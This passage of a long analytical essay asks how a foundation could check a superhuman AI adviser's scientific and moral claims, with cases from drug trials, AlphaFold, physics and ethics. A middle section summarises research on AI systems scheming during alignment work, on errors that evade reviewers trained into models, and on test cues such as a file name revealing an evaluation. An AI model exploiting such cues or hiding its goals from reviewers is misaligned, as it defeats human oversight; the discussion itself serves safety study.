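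That caution is reasonable because the people who enter the cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions cover only about four months. Betting profits are even weaker evidence. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, the sixth-best return in the market's history. When many people bet, a few will do extremely well by luck, so a result picked out afterwards is weaker evidence than a win in a tournament the forecaster entered in advance.

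The foundation would also want to know what will happen if it acts in a particular way, which these tournaments mostly don't cover. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election win would affect the chances of a stock market crash. The experts the blog consulted expected gradual improvement, but thought the systems were still worse at such questions than top superforecasters.

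Even an accurate conditional forecast can be bad advice. Suppose the foundation funds only drugs that already look promising. A forecaster could correctly predict that funded drugs are more likely to win approval, even if the money makes no difference. To learn what the money does, the foundation would need something like a randomised trial, in which funding doesn't depend on how promising a drug looks.

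### What a failed prediction refutes

The foundation's drug trial could also fail for reasons unrelated to the drug. The prediction that treated patients will decline more slowly depends on auxiliary assumptions, the further assumptions a theory needs to predict anything observable. In this trial, they include the assumptions that patients took their pills, that the dose was high enough, that the trial lasted long enough, and that the staff measured decline accurately. If the prediction fails, we can conclude only that the theory or at least one of these assumptions is false. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. The physicist Pierre Duhem raised it for physics in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. Quine extended it to our beliefs in general in 1951.

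A failed test can cast more doubt on the assumptions that were less secure to begin with. Suppose the staff are 60% confident that the drug works and, independently, 90% confident that patients took enough of it. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the trial succeeds if both are true and fails otherwise. Both have a 54% chance of being true, so the trial has a 46% chance of failing. If it fails, the probability that the drug works falls from 60% to 13%, while the probability that patients took enough falls only from 90% to 78%.

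Scientists can then test the possible explanations one at a time. Blood tests could show whether patients had enough of the drug in their bodies. If they did, the staff can rule out the dose as the explanation.

In September 2011, the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos, a type of subatomic particle, had travelled from Switzerland to Italy slightly faster than light. This result conflicted with Einstein's theory of relativity if the timing equipment was working correctly. The collaboration later found a loose fibre-optic cable, and a neighbouring experiment with its own equipment did not find neutrinos travelling faster than light.

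A superhuman adviser could make this harder by producing a plausible excuse for every failure. The staff can protect themselves by recording the auxiliary assumptions before the trial and asking for a new prediction with any later excuse. In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the path that Newton's theory predicted. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier blamed an unknown planet and calculated where it should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that position. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet called Vulcan. The two explanations were equally clever, but astronomers could test both by looking for the planets with telescopes. They never found Vulcan, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

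A successful prediction also supports a bundle of claims. If the foundation's trial succeeds, patients have reason to take the drug, but the adviser may still be wrong about why it works. The drug might slow the disease through a mechanism the adviser never considered.

### Duede's argument about opaque models

Philosophers of science have long distinguished the context of discovery, in which someone comes up with a hypothesis, from the context of justification, in which people establish whether it is true. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, applies this distinction to deep learning models, whose internal workings people mostly cannot follow. He argues that when scientists use a model's output to direct their attention to promising hypotheses, the output needs no justification of its own, because the evidence they later gather provides the justification for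 the hypothesis. The model's opacity matters when scientists treat the output itself as knowledge.

On this view the foundation can ignore the adviser's reasoning about the drug as long as it runs a trial. One objection is that the strength of the evidence from a successful trial depends partly on where the hypothesis came from. Suppose an opaque system proposes 1,000 drugs, of which 10 work, and that a trial passes 80% of the drugs that work and 5% of those that don't. The trial will pass 8 working drugs and about 50 useless ones, so a drug that passes is still probably useless. If 500 of the 1,000 had worked, the trial would have passed 400 working drugs and 25 useless ones, and the same result would justify much more confidence in a drug.

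Duede's position can survive this objection if people keep testing, because enough tests can make up for a poor source. A second, independent trial of the drugs that passed would leave about 6 that work and 2 or 3 useless ones, and a third would remove most of the remaining useless ones. But each trial costs money and takes time, and the objection is more serious where people can run only one test, or none. They then have to rely on the source's record, and Duede accepts that opacity may matter when they use the output directly.

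### Predicting the shapes of proteins

Biologists use AI predictions of protein structures directly in their work. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. Since 1994 researchers have run a blind competition called CASP every two years to test how well anyone can predict these shapes. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have determined, or will soon determine, but have not made public. Entrants receive only the amino acid sequences. Independent assessors then compare the predicted shapes with the experimental ones.

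The main score runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the real one and calculate the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right position (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of these four percentages. On the hardest proteins, the best entry scored about 40 in 2016 and just under 60 in 2018. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a system from the AI company DeepMind, had a median score of 92.4 over all the proteins and 87 on the hardest. The organisers regarded a score of around 90 as comparable to experimental accuracy.

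Nobody can trace how AlphaFold gets from a sequence to a shape, but the assessors could score its predictions against shapes that specialists had measured without its help. Luck cannot explain the scores, because a protein could fold in an astronomical number of ways. Goldman's point about questions with many possible answers applies here, except that laypeople cannot check the result themselves and have to trust the specialists' measurements.

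Most leading entries in the 2022 and 2024 competitions built on AlphaFold, and predicting the shape of a single protein was largely solved. Entrants still had more trouble with RNA and with how some proteins fit together, such as antibodies and their targets. DeepMind's public database holds more than 200 million predicted structures, while experimenters have determined about a thousandth as many. For most of these proteins, biologists therefore rely on a process check: they trust the prediction because the method did well on other proteins, and because AlphaFold's confidence scores for each part of a structure have been a useful guide to accuracy. This is weaker evidence than an experiment on the protein in question, especially if that protein differs from those that laboratories find easy to study.

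### The trial of rentosertib

Rentosertib is similar to the foundation's imagined drug. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, its developers' paper, describes how an AI system chose a protein called TNIK as a target and AI methods then generated a molecule to block it. Getting from the choice of target to a candidate drug took roughly 18 months. The developers tested the candidate in animals and then checked its safety in a placebo-controlled trial on 78 healthy people.

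The next trial, described in *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, enrolled 71 adults with the disease in China. To assess safety and tolerability, researchers randomly assigned patients in equal proportions to a placebo or one of three doses: 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. Treatment lasted up to 12 weeks, and patients continued their usual medicines. Side effects included liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium.

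Researchers also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath, which normally decreases as the lungs scar. At 12 weeks, this amount had risen by an average of 98.4 mL in the 60 mg group and fallen by 20.3 mL in the placebo group, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. The groups therefore differed by about 119 mL. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts the smallest change that matters to patients at about 80 mL.

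These results, published in 2025, are encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients, so a few unusually good or bad outcomes could shift the average a lot. The most impressive figure also comes from just one of three doses, and 12 weeks is a short time in a disease that usually worsens over years. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* says the drug's effectiveness still needs confirmation. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes a second trial of the same type, planned for 60 adults in the United States. It would again last up to 12 weeks and focus on safety, so it could add to the evidence but would not settle whether the drug works in the long run.

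The trial also shows how a successful prediction supports several claims together. If rentosertib works, the most direct explanation is that TNIK drives the scarring and the molecule blocks TNIK. The 60 mg group also had lower blood levels of substances associated with scarring, which fits this explanation, although a drug that worked by another route might lower them too. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* takes the drug's progress as support for using AI to find a target and refine a molecule when the target is well understood. It doesn't treat that progress as support for methods that predict the range of shapes a protein can take, because the developers didn't depend on them. One successful drug also can't show how often AI-designed drugs succeed, because that requires counting the failures as well.

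### Anthropic's enzyme system

The main uncertainty about rentosertib is whether the drug works, whereas the dispute over a discovery that Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026 is mostly about who made it. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) describes the find, made by Claude agents in the company's new biology laboratory. Researchers told the agents to search public DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in roughly 21 hours. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that the agents narrowed about 3,500 candidate systems to 20.

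One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside an enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. The pattern resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in the company's technical paper, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, that the repeat units are about 200 DNA letters long and appear as separate pieces of RNA when the virus infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria.

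Anthropic's scientists also built the system in the laboratory and confirmed that the row of repeats produces distinct short RNAs, which is a real but limited external check. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* reports that tests have yet to show whether the enzyme is active, whether it uses those RNAs, and what the virus gains from the system. Nobody yet knows whether ART can edit genes. The paper had not been peer reviewed when Anthropic released it. A 2021 study had already described a similar enzyme in one such virus and a non-coding stretch of DNA next to it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Feng Zhang, one of the scientists who developed CRISPR, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released.

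A group at the University of Copenhagen then said that it had found the system first. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched its work. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, the computational biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre says that he first identified the enzymes in 2022 and that his group found the associated RNAs more than a year before the announcement. He says the group used the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says its agents located on their own. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and manuscripts to Claude. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations,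 and that its biology team had no access to those conversations.

Rodríguez Mestre admits that he has no proof that Claude drew on his work. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he says that Anthropic may have used his data, but he thinks it more likely that its scientists already knew about the sequences and steered the agents towards them. He also denies that the system resembles CRISPR at all.

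The dispute gives little reason to doubt that the short RNAs exist. Anthropic's laboratory observed them, and the Copenhagen group says it had found them too. But if the two groups used the same data from 2022, their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate experiments would be.

The dispute matters much more to anyone who wants to count ART as part of Claude's record. If Claude worked only from public databases, the find is evidence that it can notice what specialists have missed. If it had access to the Copenhagen drafts, or if people steered it, it might well have found the repeats even without being good at discovery, and the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. The laboratory experiment cannot distinguish these cases, because the RNAs would look the same in all of them. CASP and the Metaculus Cup avoid this problem by collecting predictions before the answers are public. Anthropic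 could do the same with ART by having Claude publish a prediction of what the system does before any laboratory finds out.

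## Where checking fails in science

The checks described so far need an observation whose result would probably be different if the claim were false. People must also be able to afford the observation, survive it and interpret it correctly. Some scientific claims fail one of these conditions, so the foundation could receive scientific advice that is nearly as hard to check as the happy-people principle.

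### Rival interpretations of quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics describes atoms and smaller objects with a wavefunction, which physicists use to calculate the probability of each possible measurement result. Experiments have confirmed these probabilities extremely well, and computer chips and medical scanners rely on them. But physicists disagree about what the wavefunction represents. In 2025 the journal Nature asked researchers which interpretation they favoured. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, a reprint of Nature's article, reports these results from more than 1,100 replies, mainly from physicists:

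| Interpretation | Main idea | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | A particle has no definite position until someone measures it, and measurement "collapses" the wavefunction to one result | 36% |
| Epistemic | The wavefunction describes our information about the world, not the world itself | 17% |
| Many worlds | The wavefunction never collapses, and every possible result happens in its own branch of the universe | 15% |
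| Bohmian | Particles always have definite positions, and a wave guides them | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse | Wavefunctions occasionally collapse by themselves | 4% |
| Relational | Quantum states describe only relations between systems | 4% |

Most of the more than 15,000 researchers Nature emailed did not reply, so the shares may not represent physicists in general. The disagreement is still striking because the respondents all do the same calculations. Nature also asked whether an unobserved electron passes through both of two slits in a screen, and 31% of respondents said yes, 14% said no and 48% called the question meaningless. Only 24% thought their favoured interpretation was correct, while the others considered it merely adequate or useful in some circumstances.

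Many worlds and Bohmian mechanics broadly predict the same results. To the extent that they do, they are empirically equivalent, and no pattern the electrons make is evidence for one over the other (the likelihood ratio is always 1). If the adviser told the foundation that many worlds was true, repeating the famous experiments of quantum mechanics would not help to test that claim against Bohmian mechanics. Physicists could only compare the interpretations on grounds such as simplicity and coherence, much as philosophers compare theories.

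But people can wrongly think that observation cannot settle a dispute. In the 1960s the physicist John Bell considered theories in which particles have definite properties before anyone measures them and only their immediate surroundings can influence them. He showed that all such theories disagree with quantum mechanics about certain measurements on pairs of particles. Experimenters later made those measurements, and the results ruled the theories out. Spontaneous-collapse theories change the equation for the wavefunction, so experiments may be able to test them too. In 2025 one group argued that the speed at which particles tunnel through barriers conflicts with Bohmian mechanics. In Nature's survey, 58% of respondents expected experiments to help decide between the interpretations. An adviser that devised such an experiment would be more useful than one that only named the correct interpretation.

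### The multiverse

Light has had only a finite time to reach us, so we can see only part of the universe. Some cosmologists propose that conditions far beyond that part are very different, perhaps with different particles or forces. They call this a multiverse. The physicist Sean Carroll (2018), in *Beyond Falsifiability*, distinguishes five levels of testability:

1. No observation that we can even imagine would conflict with the theory.
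2. We can imagine a test, but we could never carry it out.
3. The laws of physics allow a test, but it is hopelessly impractical, such as one that needs a particle accelerator the size of the galaxy.
4. We can test some versions of the theory but not others.
5. We can carry out a decisive test.

Carroll puts the general idea of a multiverse at level 2, because nobody can look beyond the visible universe. Some versions reach level 4. In one, universes form like bubbles, and a collision with ours could have left circular marks in the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. Cosmologists have looked for these marks and set limits on how often such bubbles can form.

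He also argues that observations can support a multiverse indirectly. The cosmological constant measures the energy of empty space. In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg argued that if it varied across a multiverse, observers should expect to find a small, nonzero value, since a large one would prevent galaxies from forming. At the time, many physicists expected an unknown mechanism to make the constant exactly zero. In 1998 astronomers found that the universe's expansion was accelerating, which a small positive constant explains most easily.

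How much this supports a multiverse depends on what else could explain a small constant. Suppose a physicist in 1997 gave a 60% probability to a mechanism that made it zero, 30% to a mechanism that made it small, and 10% to a multiverse. If she thought the 1998 result was twice as likely in a multiverse as with the mechanism that made it small, the result would raise her probability for a multiverse to 40%. A colleague who agreed with her about the evidence, but started at 1% for a multiverse and 39% for the mechanism that made it small, would end at about 5%.

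In *Defend the integrity of physics* (2014), the mathematician George Ellis and the cosmologist Joe Silk reject this use of the multiverse. They object that every combination of values would exist somewhere, so its supporters could offer the same explanation whatever astronomers observed. Weinberg's argument partly avoids this objection, since a constant of exactly zero would have counted against the argument. But to say which values observers should expect, physicists need a way to compare how common different conditions are across a possibly infinite multiverse, and they have not agreed on one. Carroll accepts that the multiverse is hard to evaluate, and he thinks our confidence in it could still be between 20% and 80% a century from now.

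### Dawid's case for support without observation

String theory holds that all particles are tiny strings in a space with extra dimensions. Physicists have yet to derive specific predictions from it that they can test, but many have trusted it for decades. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017), by the philosopher Richard Dawid, offers three arguments that could justify some of this trust: physicists have looked hard for an alternative and found none, earlier theories in the field that lacked alternatives tended to succeed once physicists tested them, and string theory explains things that nobody designed it to explain.

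According to Dawid, these facts are all more likely if only a few possible theories fit what physicists already know, in which case the one they have found is more likely to be right. A failed search for alternatives might also mean that physicists weren't clever enough to find them. But that would not explain why their earlier theories kept passing tests, so the arguments are stronger together than separately. Dawid's example of well-placed trust is the Higgs mechanism, which explains how some particles get their mass. Physicists almost unanimously believed in it before experimenters found the Higgs boson in 2012. Dawid accepts that arguments of this kind have never settled a question in any science.

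Ellis and Silk reply that we can't know that a theory has no alternatives, because there may be some we haven't found. They point out that experiments have refuted many beautiful theories, including the steady-state theory, on which the universe has always looked much as it does now. They want advocates of any theory to say what evidence would make them abandon it. The point about undiscovered alternatives counts against Dawid, but the point about beauty does not, because he also rejects elegance as a basis for confidence. The physicist Carlo Rovelli, in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016), adds that string theory does have alternatives, and that any theory can appear to have none under suitable assumptions.

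*String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) objects that general relativity would be an awkward precedent for the argument from past success, because Einstein was already testing his ideas against Mercury's orbit as he developed them. A more general worry is that Dawid's approach needs optimistic starting assumptions. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) quotes his reply that these assumptions are plausible in a successful research field.

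A superhuman adviser could make the no-alternatives argument stronger. If human physicists would miss an existing alternative 60% of the time, their failure to find one favours the view that none exists by 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7 to 1. If the adviser would miss it only 5% of the time, its failure would favour that view by 20 to 1. But the foundation would have to trust the adviser's report of its search and some estimate of how often it misses alternatives. Dawid's approach therefore gives the staff reasons for belief but no external check. It also depends on observation, because he thinks such arguments carry significant weight only in a field where other theories have passed empirical tests.

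### Untestable consequences of tested theories

A theory can be testable even if some of its consequences are not. Nobody will ever observe the stars that have receded past the edge of the visible universe, but we can be much more confident about them than about string theory. The physicist Max Tegmark makes a similar point in *The Mathematical Universe* (2007). Nobody outside a black hole can see inside it, but physicists take general relativity's description of the interior seriously because the theory has correctly predicted many things they can see.

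Even ordinary science relies on some judgements that observation cannot check. One is that stars keep existing after they pass out of view. A theory's consequences are at least as probable as the theory itself, so if we are 99% confident in a theory that implies this, we should be at least 99% confident that it is true. However, a rival theory on which stars vanish at the edge of the visible universe could agree with ours about everything we will ever see. We reject that theory because it adds a complication that explains nothing. Carroll gives a similar example, a version of general relativity in which gravity becomes repulsive in 2100. All the evidence so far supports it as well as it supports Einstein's version, but no sensible physicist takes it seriously.

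Tegmark compares the interiors of black holes with the parallel worlds of quantum mechanics. Physicists who don't believe in parallel worlds can also explain the experimental successes of quantum mechanics, which weakens the comparison. A multiverse based on string theory has even less support, because string theory has not passed tests of its own. If the adviser makes an untestable claim, the foundation should ask whether it follows from a theory that has passed tests, and whether rival theories that passed the same tests contradict it.

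### Tests that cost too much or take too long

Other claims are testable in principle, but not soon or cheaply enough to help. Many versions of string theory rely on supersymmetry, which says that every known kind of particle has an undiscovered partner. Experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) have found none. As Ellis and Silk note, supporters can always say that the partners are too heavy for the collider to produce. A more powerful collider could test some of these claims.

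CERN hopes to build the Future Circular Collider in a 91-kilometre tunnel. Swissinfo's *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* puts the cost of the first phase at 15 billion Swiss francs (about $19 billion) and reports that roughly 4 billion francs of this was unfunded. CERN's Council backed the project on 22 May 2026 and expects to make a final decision in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Un anillo para descifrar el cosmos*. In late October, WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) still described the funding negotiations as difficult. Such projects can fail even after years of work, as the Superconducting Super Collider did when the US Congress cancelled it in 1993 (Canelli 2026, *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*).

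The first machine in the tunnel would collide electrons with their antiparticles from about 2045 to 2070, as Superinteressante's *Comitê oficializa planos de construir o maior acelerador de partículas do mundo* (2026) explains. It would let physicists study the Higgs boson in detail, but at lower energies than the LHC reaches. CERN would then replace it with a proton collider about seven times as powerful as the LHC. If the adviser predicted a particle that only the second machine could produce, a physicist who was 30 in 2026 would be at least 74 before anyone could look for it.

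Medicine has similar delays. If the adviser recommended taking a pill from the age of 40 to prevent dementia, a trial might need 30 years to show whether it worked. Researchers often shorten the wait by measuring something that changes sooner, such as a protein in the blood. This tests the advice only if that measure is a good guide to the outcome patients care about. In the 1980s doctors used drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats in people who had survived heart attacks, because patients with these heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs suppressed the heartbeats, but in a large trial more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo.

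### When the test could be the disaster

Suppose the adviser recommends releasing mosquitoes with a genetic change that will spread through the wild population and stop it from carrying malaria. Cage experiments could show how the change spreads over several generations. But researchers could fully test the effects on a continent's ecosystems only by releasing the mosquitoes, after which nobody could recall them.

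Whether a powerful AI system is safe can be a question of this kind. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Under the plan, AI systems would do more and more of the research needed to show that the next, more capable system is not scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the evidence was good enough, the developers would deploy that system and use it to study its successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this plan could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even if none of the systems doing the research were scheming.

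They argue that many important judgements in alignment research have no clear standard of success, and that people make systematic mistakes about them. Other sciences have this problem too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after experiments and Einstein's work forced them to. Physicists can usually correct such errors by testing and revising their theories. Psychologists find this more difficult because their hypotheses are harder to test. Alignment researchers cannot safely correct an overconfident assessment by deploying a powerful system and seeing whether it causes a catastrophe. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of the system's honesty or experiments on weaker systems, and judge how much they can infer from it about the system they want to deploy.

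Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to find than errors in human research, partly because of optimisation pressure. A system trained on reviewers' approval learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, but not the ones they miss. Suppose an untrained system makes 100 mistakes and reviewers notice 80. If training removes only those 80, the next review will find nothing wrong even though 20 mistakes remain.

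AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for, because people rarely make them. In the paper's example, an AI system doing research writes a test for scheming in a file named scheming_test.py, and the name could reveal to the system being tested that it is in a test. Some research may use concepts that no reviewer can follow. AI systems can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

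The last problem is correlated evidence, which can mislead people even when each piece of research is sound. Suppose ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the new system is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, together they favour safety by 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. But suppose they all rely on one assumption about how AI systems behave, which has a 10% chance of being false. Suppose also that, if it is false, a scheming system would produce the same reassuring results as a safe one. The combined ratio is then:

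```
1 / (0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 9.9
```

The ten papers favour safety by only about 10 to 1, and a thousand more that relied on the same assumption could not raise the ratio above 10 to 1. AIs with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions, and people may not know which ones.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two possible solutions. Developers could train AI systems on research tasks that people can check and hope that they perform equally well on the rest, but people can't easily tell whether they do. Developers could also break difficult judgements into parts that are easier to check, but they would still have to combine the parts correctly. The argument is strongest if the first serious failure would be catastrophic. If dangerous systems usually failed in small, recoverable ways first, developers could learn from those failures as engineers do. But they couldn't safely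 assume that a system capable enough to hide its intentions would fail this way.

### When researchers misread the result

An experiment can also go as planned and still mislead the people who run it. In November 2023, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that a robotic laboratory called A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Its robots mixed and heated the ingredients, and its software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays.

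In 2024 the chemists Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and several colleagues re-examined the results and concluded that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They thought about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal at random. The A-Lab team had predicted that each element would have its own positions, which would have made the compounds new. Both arrangements can produce very similar X-ray patterns, so a pattern that fitted the prediction was weak evidence for a new material. Gerbrand Ceder, who helped lead the A-Lab project, accepted that people could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Other chemists could challenge the claims within months because they could examine the X-ray data.

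AI systems have since become much more capable, but they can still draw conclusions that their experiments don't support. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and separate funds for computing. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

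One agent had to find a way to detect when a model that analyses data tables receives inputs unlike its training data. It tried a few signals from inside the model and, when these failed, concluded that no useful signal of this kind existed. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". For example, if 10 out of 100 possible signals worked, six chosen at random would all fail about 52% of the time, so six failures would favour the agent's conclusion over that possibility by only about 1.9 to 1.

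Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to improve their results. The agents had done all the engineering, debugged their equipment and written code that reproduced their findings. Someone who checked only whether the code ran and gave the reported numbers would have found nothing wrong.

AI reviewers noticed many of the problems, including the weak support for the general conclusion, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell how good the reviewers were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate.

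This evidence comes from only two papers. The graders knew that AI agents had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent failed in similar ways, although it tested its ideas on more realistic data. More recent models may do better. But the study depended on graders who had spent months on the same questions. If no human knew a question that well, people might not notice when a superhuman adviser misread an experiment on it.

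### When there are too many claims to test

As the example of the 1,000 proposed drugs showed, most of the claims that pass a good test can still be false if few were true to begin with. Suppose instead that 10% of the adviser's 1,000 claims are true, and that the test again catches 80% of true claims and passes 5% of false ones. It will pass 80 true claims and 45 false ones, so 64% of the 125 passes are true. If the staff repeat the test on the claims that passed, and the repeat is independent, the results improve quickly:

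| | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| After one test | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| After two tests | 64 | about 2 | 97% |
| After three tests | about 51 | about 0.1 | 99.8% |

The second round requires only 125 more tests, but each round also discards some true claims, and after three rounds nearly half of them are gone. The staff could instead use a stricter test from the start. A test that still caught 80% of true claims but passed only 0.5% of false ones would leave 80 true claims and about 5 false ones. It would usually need more patients or more precise measurements, so it would cost more.

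Replication helps less if both tests share a flaw. Suppose half of the 45 false claims passed because of a fault in the equipment, and the staff use the same equipment again. Those claims will pass again, along with about one of the other false claims. The second round will leave 64 true claims and about 24 false ones, so 73% of the remaining claims will be true instead of 97%.

An adviser can also make claims faster than people can test them. A laboratory that can run 1,125 tests a year can test 1,000 claims and, if 125 pass, test those again. It would need a century to do the same for 100,000 claims of the same quality. The staff could ask the adviser which claims to test first, but then they would be relying on its judgement about what to check.

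Reading the claims is not an adequate substitute for testing them. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. Someone with many weak papers can therefore get one accepted by submitting enough of them. If each has a 10% chance of acceptance, someone who submits ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted. A developer could then announce the acceptance without mentioning the rejections.

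### Dearer checks and missing checks

Most of these problems make checking more expensive but not impossible. A larger budget would pay for a collider or more replications, and independent experts could re-examine an X-ray pattern. This doesn't always help someone who has to decide now. A foundation that must choose a dementia treatment this year is in much the same position as someone judging a philosophical claim, even if a trial will settle the question in 30 years. But the foundation can pay for the trial, make smaller decisions in the meantime and change course when the results arrive. It is hard to see what trial could test the happy-people principle.

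More money would not help physicists choose between two interpretations of quantum mechanics that predict exactly the same results, or see beyond the edge of the visible universe. On those questions, physics is in much the same position as philosophy. Premise 2, that science and mathematics supply external checks, is therefore true of many scientific claims but not all. The foundation has to ask whether each scientific claim can be checked.

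Physicists can usually leave these questions open, however. An engineer can design a computer chip without deciding whether there are many worlds, because the interpretations agree about how the chip will behave. The foundation can't set the happy-people principle aside so easily if it has to choose between helping existing people and bringing more happy people into existence. The safety of a powerful AI system is more like the principle in this respect, because developers have to decide whether to deploy the system, and the observation that would show they were wrong might come too late.

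## Whether observation can test moral and metaphysical claims

People sometimes seem to observe that an act is wrong. In *Ethics and observation* (1977), the philosopher Gilbert Harman imagines rounding a corner and seeing children pour gasoline on a cat and set it on fire. A passer-by would see at once that this was wrong, without having to work it out. If such observations can test moral principles, premise 3 is false, and the foundation may have a way to check the happy-people principle. Harman argues that these observations are evidence only about the passer-by and not about right and wrong.

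### The proton and the cat

The passer-by needs moral concepts to see that the act is wrong, but Harman does not count this against the observation, because all observation depends on concepts and background beliefs. Nobody could see that a cat was burning without knowing something about cats and fire. He is concerned with how we explain the observation. Suppose a physicist looks into a cloud chamber, a device in which charged particles leave visible trails. He sees a trail of vapour and thinks, "There goes a proton." His training partly explains why he has this thought, but the best explanation also includes a proton, which caused the trail. If his training alone explained the thought equally well, the thought would not be evidence of a proton.

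To explain why the passer-by thinks the children are acting wrongly, we need to mention the children, the burning cat and the passer-by's moral outlook, but we don't seem to need the further fact that the act is wrong. Someone with that outlook would react the same way whether or not it was correct, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

The word "observation" can hide this difference because it can mean either what someone observes or the event of observing it. The principle that needless suffering is wrong might explain why the children's act is wrong, but it doesn't explain why the passer-by had the thought. Harman holds that a theory gets support from the world by explaining the event of observing. He thinks mathematics passes this test indirectly, since nobody can see the number 12 but physicists use mathematics to explain what they see. They never seem to need a purely moral assumption for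 these explanations.

Pust (2001), in *Against Explanationist Skepticism Regarding Philosophical Institutions*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. Apart from beliefs about which judgements she makes, a person is justified in believing only what belongs to the best explanation of those judgements.
2. No moral claim belongs to that explanation.
3. So nobody is justified in believing any moral claim.

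Harman thinks that a requirement like the first premise is too strong. Claims about the average American never explain what we observe about a particular American, yet we can have evidence for such claims. But the foundation would have a problem even if we could draw only the weaker conclusion that the passer-by's reaction is no evidence that his moral outlook is correct.

### Sturgeon's reply

The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon disputed Harman's second premise in *Moral explanations* (1985). He pointed out that people often explain events by citing moral facts. For example, they say that Hitler ordered the extermination of the Jews because he was morally depraved, or that opposition to slavery in the United States grew as fast as it did because slavery was so bad.

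MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* sets out the test he used. If a fact is completely irrelevant to an event, the event would have happened even without that fact. Hitler would not have given the order if he had not been depraved, because to imagine him that way we have to imagine him without his racism, paranoia and self-importance. If the children had not been acting wrongly, they would have been doing something else, such as stroking the cat, and the passer-by would not have condemned them. Moral facts can fail this test. Someone who hates children and condemns whatever they do would have condemned the stroking too, so the wrongness of the act does not explain that person's judgement.

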